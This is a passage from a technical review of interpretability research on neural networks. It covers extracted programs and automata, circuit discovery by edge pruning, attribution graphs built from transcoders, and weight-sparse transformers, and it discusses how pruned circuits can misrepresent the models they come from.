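Huang and colleagues trained both the one-layer and the four-layer network to find the most frequent character in a string, then shortened the programs with an automatic pruning procedure. The procedure adjusts a gate on each part of a program to keep the output close to the network's while using as few parts as possible, and replaces the removed parts with constants. To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, it starts with large groups of lines and splits only the groups it keeps. Later steps replace learned functions and matrices, where possible, with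 simple operations from a library, such as "select the previous position".

Both programs shrank to the same three lines. The first line calculates each character's share of the string, the second uses these shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into a prediction. For the string "abaca", the shares are 0.6 for a and 0.2 each for b and c, so the program answers a. The method of translation caused almost all the difference between 56 lines and 16 million.

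The program also leaves out details that vary between networks. Huang and colleagues trained ten one-layer networks on this task from different random starting points, and pruning left seven different graphs of connections. All seven corresponded to one program, because the program doesn't record which head performs the computation.

Another program copies a list of distinct numbers. It labels each position with the number just before it, then looks for the position whose label matches the number it has just written. To continue copying 14, 23, 6, 9 after writing 23, it finds the position labelled 23 and copies the 6 there. Researchers had already found attention heads that do this in language models and named them induction heads. Here the pruning procedure recovered the mechanism automatically.

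The bracket program has four lines. It calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that begins every string. Because the marker occurs exactly once, its share provides a unit for counting. For brackets nested up to four deep, the program allows another opening bracket only if

share of "(" - share of ")" < 4 × share of the marker.

After four opening brackets, the shares are 4/5, 0 and 1/5. Both sides equal 4/5, so the program doesn't allow a fifth opening bracket. Changing the 4 adapts the rule to any other depth. The networks trained on depths 2 and 12 gave somewhat more complicated versions, because their heads weighted the two kinds of bracket unequally.

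Counting lines can make these programs look simpler than they are. The bracket rule takes up a single line, but that line applies a learned function, and Huang and colleagues worked out what the function does by inspecting its outputs on sample inputs. In one program for copying strings, a variable has an entry for every possible sequence of three symbols, which is 1,000 entries for an alphabet of ten symbols.

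### How much exactness the short program gives up

The three-line program is no longer an exact restatement, because Huang and colleagues accept any program that agrees with the network on at least 90 percent of random test inputs. For tasks with longer outputs, the program has to agree at every position they score. They then choose the shortest program that passes.

Even the long program is exact only if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, which transformers use at several points to rescale their running totals. The amount of rescaling depends on the input, so for a real network the replacement is at best a close approximation. The 16-million-line program exactly restates a slightly altered network, and the three-line program approximates that altered network.

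Supporters of the compression view can accept this exchange if they count the corrections. The short program isn't an example of exact restatement, but supporters of that view can point out that the exact program made it possible. Ordinary circuit discovery, which looks for the parts of a network that matter to a behaviour, would have kept or removed whole heads without showing what they compute. The exact program first divided the heads' work into variables that a person can read, and its size did little harm because no one had to read the program itself.

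### Networks for which no short program appeared

Huang and colleagues tested a conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can do the task. They trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, they obtained a network that still worked on the longest inputs, and they extracted short programs from those networks. They found no acceptable program for the networks that failed on longer inputs. On formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule), 14 of 17 networks generalised to longer strings. Extraction succeeded on nine of those 14 and on none of the other three.

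Parity was one of the failures, with the best transformer right on 93.9 percent of inputs of the length it had trained on but only 63.2 percent of the longest ones. A two-state automaton computes parity, but this network had learned something else. Weiss and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a related language, which requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, and extracted the correct automaton in under two seconds. When Huang and colleagues trained a transformer on the same language, it did poorly on long strings and they got no short program from it. The size of a surrogate therefore depends on what the particular network has learned, not only on the task.

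Erratic behaviour on long inputs does not explain all the failures. Huang and colleagues tested six networks that were nearly perfect on the lengths they had trained on and poor beyond them. When the program had to match the network only on the shorter inputs, the method succeeded for three of the six. For the other three, agreement was close to zero once the fixed operation replaced layer normalisation. These three networks got the right answers by a method that the researchers could not reduce to a short program.

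The link between short programs and generalisation is weaker than the main results suggest. On one task, none of ten networks with different starting points generalised, but two still gave acceptable programs. On another, all ten generalised, but three gave no program.

The five formal languages on which the method failed despite good generalisation are the best evidence that a network can have a small surrogate even when the method doesn't find one. One of them consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. An automaton with only two states recognises this language, and the trained network scored 100 percent at every length, so the automaton matches the network on practically every string tested. The search for a program failed because the network's layer normalisation didn't behave like a fixed linear operation. It failed for the same reason on brackets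 nested up to three deep, although it succeeded at depths 2, 4 and 12.

### What a large surrogate shows about a network

The size of an exact surrogate is only an upper limit on the length of the network's shortest description. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* proposes lowering this limit systematically through compressive refinement, which restructures a network into simpler parts without changing its function.

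L* gives a lower limit on size, but only for automata. No automaton with fewer than 118 states exactly matches the network trained on strings of digits and letters. The network could still have a shorter description in a language that handles exceptions well.

Someone who knows the intended rule can test for poor generalisation by writing the rule in the surrogate's language and comparing the sizes. When L* extracts a 118-state automaton from a network trained on a seven-state rule, the network has certainly learned something other than the rule. If the task has no known rule, there is nothing to compare the surrogate with, even if it has a million parts.

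### The argument that large models have no short account

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in AI Frontiers, that for today's largest models the complexity comes from the network. The essay criticises attempts to explain networks by finding the parts and mechanisms that produce their behaviour. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could shrink this by a factor of a billion and describe the model's behaviour in less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, engineers might not have needed such a large model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's similar remark from 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

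Small transformers show that a network's size is weak evidence about the length of its shortest description, so the argument from size isn't reliable. The four-layer network for finding the most frequent character has about 3 million weights, but three lines of code reproduce nearly all of its behaviour. Huang and colleagues note that researchers often make networks larger than necessary because this helps with training.

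The argument is much stronger for a whole language model, which has to store a huge number of unrelated facts. Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to express one, because its training data are so varied. They hope that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, and they cite induction heads as a reason to think so. An explanation too long to fit in a paragraph can still be useful if people can look up the part they need.

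Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more convincingly that much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases, that compression discards these cases, and that they are often the dangerous ones. The recurrent networks support this argument, since a researcher who replaced the 118-state automaton with the seven-state rule would lose the fact that the network accepts "aca11". The 90 percent threshold for D-RASP programs creates a similar risk of discarding exceptions.

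But the same objection applies to the approach they prefer. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems without tracking every molecule, and using these patterns to strengthen or suppress traits such as honesty. These patterns also leave out exceptions. They could reasonably answer that control doesn't require a complete explanation, but then an incomplete mechanistic explanation might be useful too.

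Williams and colleagues reply to the charge that mechanistic research is reductionist by arguing that mechanisms exist at many levels, and that one made of large parts is as much a mechanism as one made of neurons. Their argument answers the comparison with molecules and weather. It also fits the D-RASP results, where the useful description was much coarser than the exact one. It doesn't answer the argument about exceptions, because moving to a higher level is one way to lose them.

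Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, considers the broader claim that as a system grows, faithful explanations of it become too large to be useful. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems designed by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on explaining. He concedes that current approaches may fail but expects researchers to find better ones. Easy access to a system makes experiments easier, but it does not shorten an accurate account of the results. Researchers had complete access to the email network, and its automaton still grew until time ran out.

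Other defenders of interpretability disagree about how fully we should aim to understand networks. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* defends the goal of full understanding and points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and rigorously faithful. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* rejects sweeping pessimism but concedes that a complete understanding down to the level of neurons is neither likely nor desirable. It attributes the complexity partly to the training algorithm and partly to the messiness of the world that the network models, neither of which a better language could remove.

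Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, which is almost the opposite of the pessimistic view. The D-RASP results support their view for many small transformers that generalise well, but leave it in doubt for those that don't. Huang and colleagues have not tried their method on a language model. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most methods that researchers do use on language models explain only how a model produces one particular token, and it remains hard to summarise a computation that extends over many tokens.

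## Circuits and attribution graphs that are too large to grasp

Researchers who study language models usually try to explain one behaviour at a time rather than the whole model. They look for the behaviour's circuit, the subset of the model's parts and connections that produces it. A circuit is much smaller than the whole model, but it is often still too large for anyone to follow.

### Circuits made of heads and layers

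A circuit is easiest to define if we draw the model as a graph. Each attention head and each MLP (a small network that processes every position separately) is a node. An edge joins two nodes if the earlier one's output is part of the running total that the later one takes as input. A circuit is a subgraph containing some of these edges.

The language model GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Each head has three separate inputs and each MLP has one, so each layer has 37 inputs. Every input can receive the initial representation of the tokens and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. Including the connections to the final output, the model has 32,491 edges.

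To test a circuit, researchers run the model with every edge outside the circuit disabled. Deleting those edges could push the model into states it never normally reaches, so researchers commonly fill them with values from a slightly altered prompt. For example, a prompt might say that Juana and Kristi found a mango in a bar, then stop just as Kristi hands it to someone. The model should answer "Juana". The altered prompt has different names, so if the model still answers "Juana", the information about who was at the bar must have travelled along the circuit's edges.

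*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for such circuits. Its method gives every edge a number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then pushes as many of these numbers as possible to 0 while keeping the output close to the full model's. On sentences like the one about the mango, the method needed about 390 edges to match GPT-2 as closely as an older method did with about 1,040.

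They also applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3,872,820 edges. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", given either an instruction or three worked examples. "Agreement" in the table is how often the circuit's answer matched the full model's.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Agreement, instruction | Accuracy, examples | Agreement, examples |
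|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 100% | 89.25% | 100% |
| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 90.00% | 74.50% | 79.00% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 84.50% | 87.25% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 79.75% | 68.25% | 72.50% |

Both circuits leave out more than 99.96 percent of the edges. The circuit for instructions loses less than three points of accuracy, but its output differs from the model's on a tenth of the prompts, so accuracy alone overstates how closely it matches the model. A thousand edges are also a lot to interpret, and each one shows only that one head or MLP feeds another, not what information it passes on. Bhaskar and colleagues examined a small region of the circuit by hand and acknowledge that fully interpreting such circuits remains challenging.

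Using smaller parts makes the graph much larger. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) point out that the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. At the level of single neurons, 2.3 million edges connect the first MLP of GPT-2 to the second, about 70 times as many as in the whole graph of heads and MLPs. They avoid this growth by pruning nodes instead of edges, and find that many neurons inside supposedly important components don't matter for the task. This shortens the list of parts but keeps every connection between those that remain.

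### A replacement model made of features

Single neurons are also hard to label, because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers at Anthropic therefore build their graphs from learned features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which begins by training a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the running total at one layer and, unlike a feature in an ordinary single-layer transcoder, can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers as well as that one.

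Let x_l be the running total that the MLP at layer l reads. The activities of the features at that layer, a_l, and the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output, ŷ_l, are

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l) and ŷ_l = D_(1→l) a_1 + D_(2→l) a_2 + ... + D_(l→l) a_l.

E_l and the D's are learned weight matrices, and JumpReLU returns its input if the input is above a threshold and zero otherwise. Training reduces the difference between ŷ_l and the MLP's real output and penalizes having many features active at once.

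The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. On average, 88 of them were active per token, and the reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 percent.

These surrogates are larger than the networks they imitate. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features on a billion tokens for Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, would take 3.8 × 10^20 operations. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the transcoder would have roughly 63 billion parameters. It is usable only because few of its features are active at once.

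The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of the MLPs and attention unchanged. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 percent confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Even so, the replacement model is far less faithful to the original's behaviour than the trees and automata extracted from small networks are to theirs.

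### An exact copy for a single prompt

The researchers next close this gap for one prompt at a time. They run the original model on the prompt, record where each head attends and how much the model rescales its running totals, and hold both fixed. Wherever the transcoder's estimate differs from the MLP's real output, they add the difference back as a constant, called an error node. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original's internal activations and output exactly.

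The surrogate exactly restates the network's computation, but only for one prompt. Its error nodes work like the corrections in a two-part code, supplying whatever the transcoder misses. Even a transcoder that had learned nothing would give a perfect match, because the error nodes would contain everything the MLPs did. The surrogate should therefore be judged by how much of the computation passes through features rather than error nodes.

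Freezing attention and rescaling also makes the effects of features on one another linear, much as fixing an activation pattern makes a ReLU network linear. If a source feature s has activity a_s, and the weight from it to a target t is w_(s→t), the edge between them has the value

A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t).

The values of all the edges into a feature add up to its total input. For example, a "Texas" feature with activity 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a "say Austin" feature contributes 2 to that feature's input. If an error node contributes another 1, the input is 3, and features account for two-thirds of it.

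An attribution graph contains all these edges for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the most likely outputs. With 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has 2,350 feature nodes. Effects run only from earlier layers to later ones and never backwards through the text, but there are still well over a million possible edges. Ameisen and colleagues say that graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts.

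### Pruning and grouping

To decide what to keep, the researchers estimate each node's influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If "say Austin" supplies half of the output's input, and "Texas" supplies 40 percent of the input to "say Austin", that path has a strength of 0.2. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the sum over paths of every length is

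A + A² + A³ + ... = (I - A)^(-1) - I,

so a computer can calculate it without listing the paths.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

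Graphs of one acronym-completion prompt, pruned at four thresholds, show the trade-off. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens still in the graph, with influential nodes weighted more heavily.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |

The first 27 nodes bring completeness to 0.58, while the last 99 add only 0.04.

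Finally, a researcher groups nodes with similar roles into supernodes by hand. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In their diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to activate "say Austin". There is also a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". Experiments on the original model supported the diagram. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made Haiku name other state capitals, and replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones made it answer "Sacramento".

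Grouping depends on what the researcher wants to show. In an acronym task, three features for the word "Digital" can form one supernode because only the word's first letter, D, matters there. Ameisen and colleagues concede that grouping probably loses information. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams account for, since the diagrams leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is about mathematics. The 80 percent figure therefore applies to the pruned graph and not to the diagram, which is all that most readers see.

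Even with this simplification, Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In those cases, a trained person usually understood the overall picture within one or two hours. Their published examples are successes and, by their own account, capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They conclude that describing these mechanisms faithfully apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

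### What graphs share with extracted trees and automata

Attribution graphs, like trees and automata, grow as they become more accurate, and researchers have to prune them to make them readable. Similarly, a transcoder with more features reconstructs the model's activations better, but each feature tends to be more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each "say during" feature responded to only some of the prompts.

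This resembles how an automaton gains states through counterexample refinement, but L* splits a state only after finding a string that shows the network treats the two halves differently. Transcoder training includes no such check, so some features in a graph may be near-duplicates, and the number of features is not a lower limit on the complexity of the model's computation.

Larger transcoders also don't bring greater mechanistic faithfulness. In one set of tests, the researchers disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match). The discrepancies grew with each layer, and the largest transcoders did slightly worse than smaller ones. In contrast, adding missing branches to an exact tree can only improve its match with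 the network.

The cross-layer design also makes graphs shorter at some loss of faithfulness. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders has an average path of 3.7 steps from input to output, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer graph. In the longer graph, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce one another over several layers, but the shorter graph collapses these repeated steps. If the original model does work through such a chain, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

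### One prompt at a time

Attribution graphs differ most from automata and trees in coverage. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, while an automaton gives an answer for every string and a tree's leaf gives a formula for a whole region of inputs. In a 2025 review with researchers from several other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces", not general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

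Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and mapped the connections among the 2,931 features that were prominent on these problems. The resulting structure was readable. Some features respond to one of the numbers, others act as entries in a lookup table (for instance, a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9), and others represent properties of the sum. But these features cover only two-digit addition, so a general account would have to be much larger. When the researchers looked at connections across all topics, many of the strongest made no sense because they joined features that are never active together.

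Even a general map of features could miss the model's method. In their review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition contain lookup tables instead. The researchers suggest that transcoders may "shatter" such geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information but not shape. A transcoder could then match the model on many prompts while turning one compact rule into thousands of entries, much as a decision tree does with parity.

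### Gaps and wrong labels

Some graphs leave out the step that needed explaining. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" earlier in the prompt promotes "Sally" in the answer. It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". The D-RASP program for copying lists spells out this induction mechanism, but the graph omits it because the method holds attention fixed. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended likewise doesn't show how Haiku picked 1945.

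Error nodes cause other gaps. Haiku refused a deliberately garbled request to write malware. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

A graph's labels can also be wrong. Unlike a test such as "x > 0" in a decision tree, a feature does not come with a stated meaning, so researchers usually name it after looking at snippets of text on which it is most active. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition features by running every possible sum, and they found numerous mistakes. They had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 32 + 53. They ask how much worse such errors must be for features related to refusal, which can't be checked against a complete list of cases.

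Their experiments partly compensate for this. Over 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence values. This is good evidence that the edges are informative on the whole, but any particular edge still needs its own test.

### Replications and circuits of neurons

The review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also covers replications. One team released a public library for making attribution graphs of small open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, EleutherAI released another, and Goodfire built its own version. By the time of the review, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia. Gemma 2 2B, like Haiku, gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" partly through an intermediate "Texas" step and partly through shortcuts that bypass it.

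Goodfire used the method to study how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Some features promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, and others worked only for years ending in numbers near 11. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. An earlier study described the mechanism somewhat differently. Goodfire's researchers suspect that sparse transcoders favour narrow features, and that comparing many graphs might reveal a more general mechanism.

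Tracing a circuit does not require learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. One task was to choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice. A circuit of about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb on its own, and disabling it removed nearly all of that preference. These circuits were as small as ones made of sparse-autoencoder features.

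Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers had used the MLPs' outputs instead of the activations of the neurons inside them, which alone made circuits about 100 times larger. Because the neurons are part of the model, a neuron circuit also needs no error nodes to stand for what a learned dictionary missed. This supports the suspicion that some of the size of these graphs comes from the units researchers choose to describe the model. But Ameisen and colleagues found neurons harder to interpret than transcoder features on automated tests, so the more faithful circuits may be harder to read.

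### Automatic summaries

Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically but found no method that covered everything they wanted to show. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since described a system that traces a circuit, groups its neurons and labels the groups without human help. The system records which tokens in the prompt raise each neuron's activity and which possible answers the neuron promotes or suppresses, then groups neurons with similar records. A language model describes each group, and another model tries to predict the records from the description alone.

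Arora and colleagues compared the system's descriptions with an expert's, using eight groups that people had already picked out for the Dallas prompt. For what activates a group, the average correlation between predicted and recorded values was 0.774 with the system's descriptions and 0.779 with the expert's. For a group's effect on the answer, it was 0.812 with the system's and 0.648 with the expert's. The system had an advantage because it could submit the best of 20 attempts.

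The researchers set ADAG to produce 64 groups when they ran it from start to finish on questions about state capitals. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 percent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Even this summary needed pruning. The main diagram shows only the 50 strongest connections and omits any group that has none of them.

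Another prompt sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that responds to the word "pills" raised the rate of harmful answers from 28 to 88 percent. The group evidently helps the model refuse, although switching it off also raised the rate of incoherent answers from 5 to 21 percent.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had the language model GPT-5 mini describe each feature in a graph of Gemma 2 2B from five snippets of text, then sort the descriptions into supernodes. A graph with 40 to 80 features cost about 5 cents, and one with about 585 cost about 60 cents. To compare the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated, they tested whether a language model could use a supernode's description to pick out one of its features, or texts that activate it, from among others.

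| Grouping | Features grouped | Supernodes | Correct feature found (chance 10%) | Correct texts found (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, whole graph | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | | | 22.1% | 54.7% |

Eight labels for more than 200 features make a readable summary. The scores show that the labels fit their groups, but not that the groups explain the model's answer. The method ignores the graph's edges when it groups features, and when applied to whole graphs, it left out well over half of the features.

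A test on 100 questions about capitals came closer to checking the explanation. The method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them, and suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely. But the researchers knew what to look for, and the task is one of the best understood in the field. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure found in earlier work.

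Patel and colleagues also used the method to look for behaviour nobody had predicted. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had another language model choose ten for people to read. In one of the two that were interesting, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

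## What is lost when a large circuit is cut down to a readable one

Researchers make a circuit readable by removing most of a larger graph and checking that what remains still gives the model's answer. The compression view depends on being able to make such cuts without making the explanation false. But a tiny circuit can give the right answer even when the removed parts mattered a great deal, because their effects may cancel out when researchers remove them all at once.

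### How removed effects cancel

Suppose four parts of a model contribute to a score. The model answers "her" if the score is above zero and "his" if it is below.

| Part | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| A | +1 |
| B | +6 |
| C | -4 |
| D | -2 |

The total is 1, so the model answers "her". If researchers remove B, C and D together, the score is still 1, because 6 - 4 - 2 = 0. A therefore looks like the whole circuit. It also passes the reverse test, in which researchers remove the circuit and keep everything else, because the score falls to 0 and the model no longer prefers "her". But removing B alone lowers the score to -5 and changes the answer to "his". The one-part circuit leaves out B, even though B contributes more to the answer "her" than any other part.

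The omission can make the circuit mispredict the model's output on other prompts. If C contributes -8 on the next prompt and nothing else changes, the model's score is -3 and it outputs "his", while the circuit still predicts "her".

A search can also find circuits for answers that the model doesn't give. For example, keeping only C gives -4 and the answer "his". Four parts have 16 subsets, but a thousand parts have more than 10^300, so an automatic search for a small subset with a particular output has an enormous number to choose from.

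A stricter test requires the circuit to give the right answer whichever of the other parts are switched back on. A alone fails, because adding C brings the score to -3. A and B together pass, because they score 7 on their own and still score 1 with C and D both switched on. The smallest circuit that passes this test therefore has two parts, but accounting for the exact score takes all four, since removing any one changes it.

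### Training networks to have small circuits

One way to get small circuits is to train a network that has them from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

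After each step of ordinary training, the procedure sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The network starts with nearly all its weights in use, and the share that can stay nonzero shrinks over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, a pruning procedure searched for the fewest nodes (units as small as a single neuron) that kept the error below a set level, and froze every other node at its average value. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

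One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit's neurons and attention channels have only 41 connections to the network in total, so someone might be able to trace the mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

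A circuit for closing nested lists has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and cause an error. Gao and colleagues tried long nested lists on the unpruned model, and it closed them incorrectly. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. These predictions are better evidence of mechanistic faithfulness than matching outputs on the original task, because they concern the unpruned model on unfamiliar inputs.

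In a LessWrong summary with the same title, leogao (2025) describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent", unlike attribution graphs.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a network of fixed size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also expect complex behaviour to produce extremely large circuits, and say some of it may have no simple description.

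These models show that a network can have short, accurate explanations if researchers train it to have them, but they don't shorten the explanation of an existing dense network. As a first step towards doing so, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The two models evidently share some signals, but that doesn't show that the dense model uses the same small circuit.

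### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

Gao and colleagues also removed each circuit from the otherwise intact model and found that the model then did badly on the task. The example of part A shows that a circuit can pass this test and still leave out something important. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) looked for such failures in small sparse models trained on children's stories. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones and that the circuits look interpretable, but found several signs that pruning misrepresents the model.

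The first test used a nonsense task in which the pruned model had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when", and the same sentence with a boy's name with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version of the task, answering "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but there is no reason to expect the original model to have any mechanism for it.

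In one circuit for the sensible version, pruning removed a step that the model uses. An attention head in the original model attends from the end of the prompt back to the name. The pruned circuit has no nodes that control where the head attends, so the head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because its remaining nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

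Other nodes changed their roles. In one pruned circuit, a node is negative on questions and near zero elsewhere, so it serves as a question detector. In the original model, its value at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate whether the sentence is a question, so a label based on the pruned circuit would be wrong for the original model.

Drori also tested whether circuits generalise as the model does, using prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the correct pronoun refers to the first person named. All the prompts used for pruning named one male and one female character, so a circuit could also succeed by predicting the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. The original model predicted the correct pronoun 81 percent of the time when both characters had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the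 required accuracy, but many of the resulting circuits used only the shortcut and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both characters had the same gender.

Layer normalisation may be part of the explanation. Pruning makes the running total smaller, and the final normalisation step then magnifies whatever is left, so a weak push towards the right answer becomes strong. When Drori held the rescaling fixed, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so the rescaling can't be the whole problem.

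These results don't show that the circuits Gao and colleagues published are unfaithful. Drori replaced removed values with zero instead of their average because this usually gave smaller circuits. A commenter on the post who appears to be on the OpenAI team wrote that "in our experiments we generally found the opposite", but praised the evidence that nodes change their roles. Drori concedes that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant values with ones the model produced on other inputs.

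Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, which leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports sparse training by studying single weights, including weights from OpenAI's and Drori's models. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are individually interpretable, far more than in dense models.

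In another comment below Drori's post, a researcher who works on splitting up networks' weights blames cancelling effects. The researcher argues that removing many nodes from a large graph can produce almost any result with very few nodes left, and suspects that recent work on circuits of neurons has the same problem, but hasn't checked. This probably refers to the work of Arora and colleagues. Their 200-neuron circuit worked on its own and the model needed it, but both are also true of part A.

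### Dividing the weights into pieces

That comment's proposed remedy is to let an adversary decide which rejected parts to switch back on. Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues build this idea into adversarial parameter decomposition, which they introduce in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Unlike a transcoder, this method divides the network's own weights into pieces called subcomponents.

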